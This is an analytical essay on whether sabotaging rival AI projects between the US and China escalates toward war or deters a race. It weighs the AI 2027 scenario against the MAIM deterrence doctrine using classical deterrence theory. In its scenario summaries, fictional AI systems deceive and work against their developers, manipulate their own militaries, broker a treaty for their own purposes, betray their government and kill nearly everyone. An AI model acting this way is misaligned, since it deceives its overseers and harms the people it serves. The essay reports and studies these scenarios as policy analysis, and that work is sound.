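# Sabotage of rival AI projects: escalation risk or deterrent?

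## What sabotage of an AI project means and what deterrence requires

Sabotage of an AI project is the deliberate disruption of a rival's work on advanced AI, by insiders, cyberattack or physical strike. Writers on the AI competition between the United States and China disagree about where such attacks would lead. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, presents them as steps toward war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month earlier, presents the threat of the same attacks as a deterrent. Its doctrine, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), assumes that rivals will disable the project of any state that bids for AI dominance, and that a state that expects this will hold back. Judging between the two accounts requires knowing what an AI project consists of and what a state must do to deter its rivals.

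### What there is to attack

Developers make a leading AI model in a training run, in which a very large number of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers using a mass of data. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file. An attacker could target the data centre (including its power supply and cooling), the training run, the weights, the staff, or the supply of chips. The argument that follows depends most on how much of this the owner can recover after an attack.

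Owners can keep copies of weights, code and training data in several places, so deleting one copy does little harm. Theft leaves the original in place, and the owner loses only exclusivity, which can wipe out a lead without slowing the project. Tampering is harder to recover from than deletion, because backups made afterward also contain the fault, and the owner has to notice that something is wrong before restoring a clean copy. This may take a while. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so a disappointing model is not proof of an attack.

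Destroyed chips, electrical transformers and cooling plants can't be restored from a copy, so the owner has to buy replacements and wait for factories to make them. Few companies can produce the leading AI chips, and Taiwan is central to that production. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about power grids in general, note that damaged transformers can take years to replace. They also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because officials can count and track chips but not algorithms. An attack on a chip factory would harm all its customers, possibly including the attacker.

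Staff fall in between. A project can hire a new researcher, but that person will not have the working knowledge of the one who left. Employees can also give a saboteur access to the project. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders, some of them acting under extortion, first among the means of covert sabotage.

Lost time is the one thing that no owner of a sabotaged AI project can recover. Whether losing a few months matters depends on what the rivals believe is at stake.

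### Why a state might care enough to attack

The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, argues in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that any state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's security, including its own, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere in either case.

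Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of the first danger. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries widely, for instance with a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure in one attack, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding every missile submarine or mobile launcher, or by building missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. All of this is speculation about systems that nobody has built, but it affects deterrence as soon as a government believes it, because leaders act on what they fear.

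Fear of an accident and fear of conquest call for different remedies, and those remedies conflict. If a developer could prove that its system follows orders, the proof would calm a rival who feared an accident but alarm one who feared conquest, because a would-be conqueror wants an obedient superintelligence. Good safety work therefore cannot reassure an adversary by itself; the adversary must also believe that the owner does not intend conquest.

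Both fears are strongest in the case of intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues use this term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors, as distinct from AI-assisted research by humans. In their example, one system does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, so 10,000 copies would, on paper, equal a million researchers. They then assume a far smaller gain, a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

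A short lead can look decisive once a recursion begins. Suppose that project A is three months ahead of project B and begins a recursion at ten times the old pace. By the time B begins its own, A has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. A is still three months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as wide, and it will stay wide until B's recursion catches up, which A may prevent. How much this is worth to A depends on whether the speedup lasts and whether A can turn better AI into usable power within those three months. The example assumes both. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely. They also think that a state which starts a full-throttle recursion with today's safeguards will probably lose control of it, so the winner of the race may gain nothing.

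### What makes a threat deter

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the opponent expect to be worse off for it. It works by persuading the opponent rather than simply stopping them. The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted brute force with the power to hurt in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He argued that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, since a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

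Sabotage of an AI project can be brute force or a coercive threat. An attack that wrecks a training run is brute force, because it can succeed whatever the victim wants. The prospect of that attack is a coercive threat, which has failed once the attacker goes ahead. Proof that states can wreck one another's projects would therefore not show that the threat of sabotage deters anyone from starting one.

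In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) drew the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which discourages it by threatening retaliation. The usual examples are a strong border garrison for denial and the threat of a nuclear strike on the invader's cities for punishment.

A simple inequality shows what either kind has to achieve. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, takes it from the political scientist Alexander George:

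p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Deterrence is likely to hold when the aggressor believes that p > B / (B + C + R), where p is the probability that the deterring state responds, B the benefit of getting away with the sabotage, C the cost to the aggressor, and R the damage that the aggressor expects to suffer. The probability must exceed 50 per cent if B equals C + R, and 90 per cent if B is nine times C + R.

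The belief that a lead of months in AI brings decisive power would push a rival toward sabotage, but the same belief raises B for the state building the AI. The stronger that belief is, the more certain an attack must look to deter the builder.

Punishment and denial satisfy the inequality in different ways. Drawing on Snyder, Yamashita describes punishment as very damaging but unlikely, because a state will hesitate to carry out a terrible threat when the other side can answer in kind. Denial does less damage, but the opponent has more reason to expect it. A threat to disable an AI project is mostly denial, since it is meant to convince the rival that its bid for dominance will fail. Threats against a rival's other assets, which Hendrycks and colleagues place at the top of their escalation ladder, are punishment.

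But sabotage is an unusual form of denial because the saboteur has to act inside another country, while a garrison defends its own ground. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of his book, treated the national border as the rough line between threats that are believable without being stated and threats that a state must work to make believable. No one doubts that a country will fight for its homeland, but it is much less certain that it will attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over a training run.

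*Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, argues that denial is easier to signal than a willingness to punish, because a state can show its capability in exercises and demonstrations. It adds that the same capability is useful for defence if deterrence fails. This second advantage also applies to sabotage, since a state that can disable a project can still do so after its threat has failed. The signalling advantage applies poorly, at least to cyberattack, because showing a rival a way into its network also shows it what to repair.

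### Credibility and assurance

Schelling thought the hard part of deterrence was conveying intentions. One remedy was to give up the option of backing down. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy must decide whether there will be a clash. Schelling said the enemy then has the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase he borrowed from the law of accidents. A state that wants to deter an AI project would have to make a similar commitment, so that its response follows almost automatically when the rival crosses a known line.

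Drawing such a line is difficult when the activity has already begun. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make the opponent do something. Compellence needs a deadline, usually requires the threatening side to move first, and raises the question of how much compliance is enough. He added that a threat to make someone stop an activity under way shares some features of compellence. This applies to AI projects, which are already under way. "Do not begin a recursion" has the form of a deterrent demand, but the work that leads up to a recursion resembles ordinary AI research, so the rival may reasonably ask which experiments it has to give up. Schelling saw this problem in demands to end subversion, an activity he called "complex, ill defined, and hard to observe or attribute".

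Deterrence also requires assurance, because "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you stop I won't". Schelling thought that strategists neglected this assurance because in ordinary deterrence it goes without saying. An enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. A government that expects sabotage however it behaves has reason to hurry its AI project, hide it, or attack the saboteur first. To deter destabilizing projects, a state must therefore be able to tell them from harmless ones, and must visibly leave the harmless ones alone over a long period.

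### Prevention, pre-emption and the nuclear model

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first as tension rises. It breaks down when each side thinks that whoever waits will lose. The attack that follows can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack targets an opponent who seems about to strike. A preventive attack comes earlier, when no assault is imminent, to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

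Sabotage of an AI project is normally preventive. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents for the temptation to attack early: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built arsenals. These precedents show that leaders and thinkers will consider preventive attacks, but they are weak evidence that a state building something dangerous should expect one. Pre-emption comes a step later, when a government that sees sabotage coming decides to disable the saboteur's forces or networks first.

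The model for most of this thinking is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear first strike would bring devastating retaliation. MAD depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that can survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. When both sides have them, striking first gains nothing. Missile defences threaten this arrangement, since a state that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might risk a first strike. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences to deliberately keep both countries open to attack. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

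For AI, a second strike would have to be the victim's remaining ability to sabotage the attacker's project in return. Without it, a state that disables a rival's project keeps its own running. The victim could probably still retaliate, because its hackers and spies do not work in the damaged data centre, but retaliation may come too late to matter if the attacker has already completed recursive self-improvement.

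Nuclear weapons are also directly relevant to sabotage, since the most likely rivals both have them. Yamashita quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on the stability-instability paradox, which holds that when neither side can expect to gain from an all-out nuclear war, both can risk smaller acts of violence with less fear of starting one. Jervis was thinking of a conventional war in Europe, but the same reasoning implies that MAD would make it easier to risk a cyberattack on a training run, which is a much smaller act.

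## How AI 2027 and similar forecasts depict sabotage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story that fits Jervis's paradox. It follows an AI race month by month from 2025, in which the United States and China steal, hack and threaten without ever going to war. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they ran tabletop exercises along the way. They call much of the result guesswork, and they think AI progress in 2027, when most of the sabotage happens, could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. A story also has to pick one outcome at every fork, so it may leave out events they thought quite likely.

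Two invented companies stand in for the real ones: OpenBrain is the American leader and DeepCent the Chinese one.

### From a theft to a plan for strikes

In AI 2027, the Chinese government decides in mid-2026 that it can no longer ignore the AI race. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The government begins to merge the country's AI companies around DeepCent and sends over 80 per cent of new chips to a single guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Before the first cyberattack in the story, some Party members are already talking about blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips.

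In AI 2027, China's intelligence agencies think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's best model, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and there are clear signs of a state operation.

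In AI 2027, the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in retaliation for the theft of an AI model. They do no serious immediate damage, because 40 per cent of China's AI computing power sits at a guarded site that the Chinese have cut off from outside networks and divided internally. Both governments move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. Meanwhile, DeepCent adapts the stolen model to its own chips, which within a month or so are working almost as efficiently as American ones.

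In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithmic research 25 times faster by August, compared with 10 times for DeepCent. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In case the American lead comes under threat, the White House plans for the possibility of taking data centres from weaker American companies and giving them to OpenBrain. As a last resort, it asks the Pentagon to plan physical strikes on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, doves want to attempt another theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, but Washington would rather extend its lead.

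In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. A committee of company managers and officials must decide whether to stop using it. DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind, so slowing down would lose OpenBrain's lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent or reach a last-minute treaty. Sabotage would by now probably require physical strikes, and the committee sees both options as "extreme and unlikely". It votes 6–4, and AI 2027 has one ending in which the majority chooses to race and another in which it chooses to slow down.

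### Two endings without a war

In November 2027 of AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, promises its overseers services including "untraceable cyberattacks on China". They give it more autonomy in these areas, but the text describes no such attack. China is now three months behind. Its leader understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and he has begun to fear that the AIs are out of control. He offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

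In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country's military during 2028 that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and an arms build-up follows. The two AIs then broker a peace treaty that serves their own purposes, and in 2030 the AI that replaced them kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The rivalry between the two countries matters in this scenario because it makes each of them hurry and hand power to systems it doesn't understand, not because it leads to war.

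Sabotage plays a larger part in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds a less capable model that humans can monitor, and loses its lead. By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent are about level and very well guarded, and each is hacking the other with partial success. The American attacks and the threat of more slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, while OpenBrain is slowed less. Part of DeepCent's slowdown comes from having to test each dataset many times for tampering.

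The President has merged the computing power of the other American companies into OpenBrain, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Kokotajlo and colleagues link here to the MAIM paper, which they summarise as arguing that the dynamics of nuclear deterrence apply to some extent to advanced AI. Diplomats weigh war, a halt to AI development, a merged international project and an inspection agency, but in the end the two governments do nothing.

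By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its AIs look for ways to disrupt what the guarded site needs from outside, such as chips, staff and electricity, and China's progress slows by 40 per cent. China makes vague threats of war. OpenBrain's model warns the President that racing on could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. He races anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that a deal would probably come before any nuclear use. He turns out to be right, and the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty that summer. But the AI that China built to win the race has secretly agreed to betray its government. Around 2030 it carries out the act of sabotage with the largest effect in this ending, disrupting the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and the government falls.

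Across both endings of AI 2027, governments carry out one major theft and a long series of cyberattacks, and the American campaign eventually targets the Chinese site's supplies. Neither government fires a missile at a data centre or invades Taiwan.

### How much the attacks achieve

Romeo Dean, one of AI 2027's five writers, estimates in the companion paper *Security Forecast* (2025) how much each side's cyber sabotage lowers the other's research multiplier in the race ending. He ties the estimates to the "hacking horizon" of each side's best AI. The hacking horizon is the length of hacking task that the AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top team of five people would need.

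| | American sabotage slows China by | Chinese sabotage slows the US by | American hacking horizon | Chinese hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours |

If each of these percentages rose evenly between the dates given, DeepCent would lose about 40 days of work to American sabotage during 2027, about 30 of them after August. OpenBrain would lose about 10 days to Chinese sabotage. Between December 2026 and April 2027, the period that includes the President's retaliation, DeepCent would lose only about three days. The 40 per cent cut at the end of the year is large, but DeepCent's multiplier has reached 200 by then, so it is still moving far faster than any human laboratory.

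In Dean's forecast, neither side makes sabotage a priority before 2026, when both try minor tampering with training data. The attacks grow more aggressive after the theft, but at first the attackers want to stay hidden, because a fault that goes unnoticed can disrupt a project for weeks or months. Later, when tensions are already high, they care less about being discovered. Defence improves at the same time, because each side's AIs also find and repair weaknesses. Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 the balance between attack and defence will approach a limit that favours the defender.

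The table rests on thin evidence. Dean asked the ten participants in a January 2025 workshop how far ahead in hacking American AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months. They estimated that its hacking horizon would have to be about 23 times as long as China's. Dean projects that it will be four times as long in August 2027 and fifty times as long in December, so the jump from 10 to 40 per cent follows from an assumed leap in AI hacking skill and the workshop's estimate.

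The paper's example of its sabotage measure also doesn't match its table. Dean writes that Chinese sabotage held the American multiplier to 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a loss of 10 per cent, but his table gives 3 per cent for Chinese sabotage that month and 10 per cent for American attacks on China. The mismatch doesn't affect the story, but it is a reason to treat the figures as no more than informed guesses.

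### Why China does not disable the American project

In AI 2027, China has strong reasons to attack by the autumn of 2027. Its leaders know they are falling behind and believe that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military power. Proponents of MAIM would expect a state in this position to disable OpenBrain, or at least threaten to. AI 2027 has China bargain instead and gives no explicit reason for its restraint.

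Some details in AI 2027 partly explain why China doesn't sabotage OpenBrain more. China's hackers are too weak because their AIs are worse at hacking than the American ones. In Dean's account, they slow OpenBrain by 5 per cent at most. China's last spy inside OpenBrain is gone by August, when the American government starts wiretapping employees, so China loses its best route for sabotage from within. OpenBrain's computers are also spread over campuses across the United States, while most of China's are at one site. While the spy was in place, China also had a reason to leave OpenBrain intact, since it could steal research secrets.

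AI 2027 is less convincing on physical attack. A strike on American soil would be an act of war against a nuclear power, which may be reason enough to rule it out. The Chinese hawks' alternative, action against Taiwan, would cut off new chips but leave those already in American data centres running, so it would work slowly in a race measured in months. Still, China could gain a lot from a successful attack. In July the other American companies have only just approached what OpenBrain had in January, while in August China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. If China could disable OpenBrain alone, DeepCent would probably take the lead.

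In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government considers war. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the treaty options fail because neither side wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technical means of checking on the other. They do not explain why China then refrains from war. A reader could accept everything in the story up to December 2027 and still think that China would have attacked then.

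### What the story takes for granted

In AI 2027, both governments know almost to the month how far apart the American and Chinese AI projects are. China learns about OpenBrain's plans from its spies until August and from the press in October. By November it has no known source inside the company, yet its leader still judges his position correctly. American officials note in August that large data centres are hard to miss. Kokotajlo and colleagues are more cautious in an appendix on verifying a treaty. They rate spying as the most vulnerable verification method because a state could train a model on hidden and tightly guarded servers.

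In AI 2027, a rival can see a project's speed and size fairly well, but the danger that its developers will lose control of their AI is hard to see even from inside. OpenBrain's own researchers, with full access to Agent-4, can't agree on whether it is working against them, and a foreign government could hardly judge its loyalty better.

In AI 2027, attribution is easy where it matters most, because OpenBrain detects the theft while it is happening and nobody doubts who is behind it. Dean is less sure. He expects the American government to find out about such a theft within a month, but participants in the workshop put the chance of that at 47 per cent. Sabotage is harder to notice than theft, so DeepCent repeatedly tests its data. But neither side needs proof of a particular attack, since each already assumes that the other is attacking all the time.

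The most important assumption concerns recovery. Dean models sabotage as a percentage reduction in a project's speed, so the forecast can't represent an attack that stops a project or sets it back several months. In both endings, the victims keep working after every attack. Only a physical strike might have caused a long stoppage, and AI 2027 never estimates what one would achieve because none takes place. The guarded site would be an unusually good target for a strike. By August it holds 60 per cent of China's AI computing power, and this concentration exposes DeepCent to missiles even though it protects the company from hackers. The site is also at what AI 2027 calls the world's largest nuclear power plant, which would make a strike far more frightening than the loss of some chips.

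Dean's figures also assume that hacking skill comes from better AI, so the side ahead in the race is the better saboteur. In December 2027, American sabotage sets China back eight times as much, proportionally, as Chinese sabotage sets back the United States. Deterrence under MAIM requires the trailing state to be able to disable the leader's project, but in this scenario it can do very little to the leader, at least through cyberattacks.

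### Other forecasts

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI laboratories should lock down their secrets and that the United States should keep a comfortable lead so that it would have time to make its AI safe. *AI 2027* links to the chapter on securing laboratories when it mentions the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain. In *AI 2027*, the Americans fail on both counts, and a two-month lead becomes an argument for continuing to use a model that its own makers distrust.

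Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, explains why he and his co-writers expect trouble between states by comparing the first country to reach superintelligence to a country that alone has nuclear weapons. If the comparison holds, the months before one side reaches superintelligence are the unstable ones, because they are the other side's last chance to prevent it. He thinks cyberwarfare will probably be the first serious AI-driven threat between countries. Sabotage fits this picture well, since a frightened government can do it early and without declaring war.

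Sabotage escalates into war in one branch of *a 2032 takeoff story*, a later forecast on LessWrong. There, AI can do the work of the best programmers but is still about 18 months from superintelligence. China has edged ahead because it has more researchers and has built more robots, which it used to add computing power. The United States heavily sabotages the Chinese project. After about a year of sabotage by both sides, a war of drones and robots begins, and China wins because its industry expands faster.

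This scenario is only a few lines long and doesn't say which attack turned sabotage into war, so it is weak evidence that sabotage escalates. Unlike *AI 2027*, it makes the saboteur the side that is falling behind. Superintelligence also takes longer to arrive, which leaves time for repeated retaliation and for industrial capacity to decide the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the race moves so fast that AIs take over diplomacy before either government goes to war. A slower race may help work on controlling AI but also make war more likely.

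*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, another narrative, borrows the name OpenBrain but depicts no sabotage of the rival's laboratories. China can't keep up using older and smuggled chips, so it moves its planned invasion of Taiwan forward by a year or two, to late 2026. The United States postures but stays out. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands, so China doesn't get the chips it needs. The story illustrates how a state that is losing the race may try to seize the chip supply instead of attacking the rival project, and may lose that supply in the attempt.

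### The case that sabotage inflames a race

These forecasts support a serious argument against sabotage, even if it does not lead to war. The threat of sabotage alone can make a rival's project harder to attack and monitor. According to Dean, China secures its project in 2026 mainly because it fears American cyberattacks. That fear helps drive it to put its best chips at one guarded site, cut outside connections and restrict its researchers. Because of these measures, the attacks can do little damage by the time the President orders them.

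By the reckoning above, the attacks set DeepCent back only a few days by April and less than two weeks by August. But they give Chinese leaders evidence that the United States will attack their project whether or not it threatens anyone, which is the expectation Schelling warned about. The same suspicion later hinders a treaty, because neither side believes the other will keep its word.

The side that does worse in an exchange of cyberattacks also has to find another way to respond. In AI 2027, China can't match American hacking, so its hawks turn to Taiwan, where China is strong. When one side can't retaliate in kind, the conflict is more likely to move from hacking to military force. A failed cyberattack could therefore raise the risk of war even though it did no damage.

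Sabotage that is too weak to stop a race can still make people less careful. If Chinese attacks cut OpenBrain's two-month lead by another few weeks, that would strengthen the case for continuing to use Agent-4. If American attacks delayed DeepCent by a few weeks, it would have less time to find out whether its own model was safe. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects its model but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a method that seems likely to work and hopes that it does.

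AI 2027 is weaker evidence that sabotage causes escalation than it looks, because the story offers other causes for nearly everything that sabotage is supposed to cause. Most of the hostility would remain without the American cyberattacks. Chinese officials were talking about Taiwan before the first attack, the theft of Agent-2 angered Washington, and the shortage of chips would have frightened Beijing in any case.

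AI 2027 also depicts sabotage as sometimes useful. The October committee would have found it easier to stop using Agent-4 if the government had been able to delay DeepCent, and in the slowdown ending the Americans do slow DeepCent, by 25 and then 40 per cent. This helps OpenBrain regain the lead with a safer model, although its fivefold advantage in computing power probably helps more. Sabotaging a rival might therefore gain a state some time for safety, provided the rival doesn't go to war over it.

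Neither ending of AI 2027 shows whether a threat of sabotage could have prevented the race, because nobody makes such a threat clearly and in time. The President attacks DeepCent to punish a theft and doesn't tell China what it must do to end the attacks. China never says which step by OpenBrain would lead it to strike. It comes closest with vague threats in early 2028, when the American project is already approaching superintelligence and the President has decided that China is probably bluffing.

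## The case that the threat of sabotage deters a race

Hendrycks and colleagues think that real governments, unlike those in *AI 2027*, would take the danger of sabotage seriously, and that this would keep them from racing for dominance at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any state that gets close to superintelligence threatens the survival of the others. If it controls the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
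2. A project big enough to build superintelligence is easy to spy on and hard to defend.
3. Rivals will therefore disable such a project before it succeeds.
4. A state that knows all this will expect its project to fail, so it will not start one.

Most of this argument is a prediction that attacks will happen, and only the last step concerns deterrence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises the paper as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. A reader could accept that forecast and still expect a race, because governments sometimes begin things that others have promised to stop.

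### Why rivals would attack

Not every dangerous AI would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks gave examples in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). A model with expert knowledge of viruses would worry governments mainly because terrorists might get hold of it, which gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate. An AI that could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent would be more likely to provoke sabotage. Superintelligence is the extreme case because it could do many kinds of weapons research at once.

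Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critics of MAIM, question whether either side could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They point out that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Companies have commercial reasons to promise a speedup, so their plans are poor evidence that it will happen. But governments hear the same promises, and the argument holds as long as they fear a recursion.

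Hendrycks thinks that nobody could hide a project of the necessary size. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He called the United States "basically an open book" on AI, since a foreign intelligence service could read the companies' internal messages and put pressure on employees who have family abroad, though he added that he was not calling those employees spies. He saw no need for China to spy more, but wanted the United States to improve its spying on foreign projects. If he was right, the deterrent was uneven in 2025, because China could see American projects much better than the United States could see Chinese ones.

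Supporters of this view argue that these projects are hard to defend because of their size. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) points out that data centres have fixed, known addresses. In March 2026, Iran targeted two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

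Critics also doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers watch foreign laboratories and prepare attacks on them even when the stakes are low, because that is their job. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the stakes as American ones. This is a good reason to expect plans for sabotage to exist. It is less certain that a leader would approve one, since that depends on how much the leader fears the project and how the victim might respond.

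### The default condition

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition because they think that AI projects are already exposed, that the major powers can already disrupt them, and that each power already has reason to fear another's success. In their view, states need only recognise this situation, without signing a treaty or building a new weapon. They say in their answers to likely questions that they are not advocating attacks on AI projects.

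Mutual assured destruction grew out of the stockpiling of nuclear weapons, and governments only later accepted it and protected it with agreements such as the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to accept and protect a similar standoff over AI, which they believe would arise anyway.

But "default" was a strong word to use in March 2025. Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea. He expected AI to become more prominent that year and officials to work out the implications. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety presented the strategy as a "new proposal" that policymakers must put into action. The "new proposal" also includes the paper's advice on economic competition and on keeping AI away from terrorists, so the term doesn't flatly contradict "default".

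By September 2025 the meaning of MAIM had shifted. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption" and MAIM as the more orderly arrangement that governments could make out of it. They predict that states will sabotage the projects that frighten them most, and recommend that states make the threat clear, limited and avoidable. If the prediction is right and governments ignore the recommendation, the result will look more like *AI 2027* than like a stable standoff.

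### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible hostile acts by severity, beginning with espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and which parts of the project matter. Espionage does no damage itself, but every later step depends on it.

Covert sabotage comes next, with insiders tampering with the project or hackers quietly degrading the training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that secretly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Covert sabotage carries little diplomatic risk because the project's owner may never know about the attack, but for the same reason it may not serve as a warning.

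If the need for secrecy limits a state's sabotage too much, the state can move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant. If those fail, some leaders may consider physical strikes on data centres, reasoning that letting one state risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. At the highest level of escalation, a state threatens assets unrelated to AI, or the dispute merges with an existing military confrontation and becomes part of a wider conflict.

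Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. In the interview, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" because a cyberattack can disable a data centre's power plant. He also considered them extremely escalatory. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a September 2026 report in which Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, similarly lists infiltration and cyberattack before bombing.

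Whether this optimism about cyberattack is justified depends on how well the rival protects its project. In *AI 2027*, by October 2027 sabotaging the guarded Chinese site would probably take physical strikes. If projects become that secure, a state that wants to disable one must either do nothing or start something close to a war. The threat of sabotage therefore deters best while options between those two, such as cyberattack, still work.

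Hendrycks and Khoja also see the ladder as a way to communicate. A state would raise the pressure gradually to show its rival how worried it was and that it was willing to go further. If all other communication failed, the rival would learn from an early attack that it had crossed a line. If the rival then fortified its project and refused to negotiate, they think that other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That inference is doubtful, since fortification may be a sign of fear. In Dean's forecast, China secures its project mainly because it fears American cyberattacks.

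### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the default to look after itself. They propose several measures to keep sabotage rare and limited:

- **A clear escalation ladder:** each side should know that the others are ready to sabotage a destabilizing project, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- **Control of chip smuggling:** keeping large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists leaves the decisions with governments that a threat can deter.
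- **Better cyber options:** a state that can disable a project by cyberattack has less reason to use missiles.
- **Remote siting:** data centres far from cities put fewer civilians at risk if someone attacks them.
- **Telling destabilizing projects from ordinary services:** this spares data centres that merely run everyday AI products, and gives states a safe kind of AI work to continue.
- **Inspection:** rivals would not have to rely on spying alone, and AI inspectors might one day report whether a site complies without revealing its secrets.

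They also want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, for the same reason that the superpowers once limited missile defences. Rivals could not stop a project they could not sabotage, and even a rumour of such a project could cause alarm. Hendrycks applied this argument to American companies, saying that protecting them against a superpower's spies would take many years, lose them many of their researchers and make the situation less stable. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to reduce suspicion.

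Under MAIM, poor security helps to keep the peace. This is close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice in *Situational Awareness*, and *AI 2027* also treats poor security as a failure. The views differ on whether a lead can be safe. Aschenbrenner thought it could, which would make the lead worth protecting, but if rivals would attack rather than accept it, protecting it makes an attack come sooner.

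A government would still find this advice hard to follow, because it would have to leave its most valuable technology open to a rival's spies and saboteurs and trust them to use that access only to stop a recursion. A spy who can learn whether a project is dangerous can also steal its research. The ABM Treaty didn't create this risk, because leaving a city without missile defences doesn't help the enemy build better missiles.

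### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks said that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that there are many differences. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as an additional shared vulnerability that exists alongside MAD and doesn't replace it. These are the main differences:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | A project that rivals consider destabilizing |
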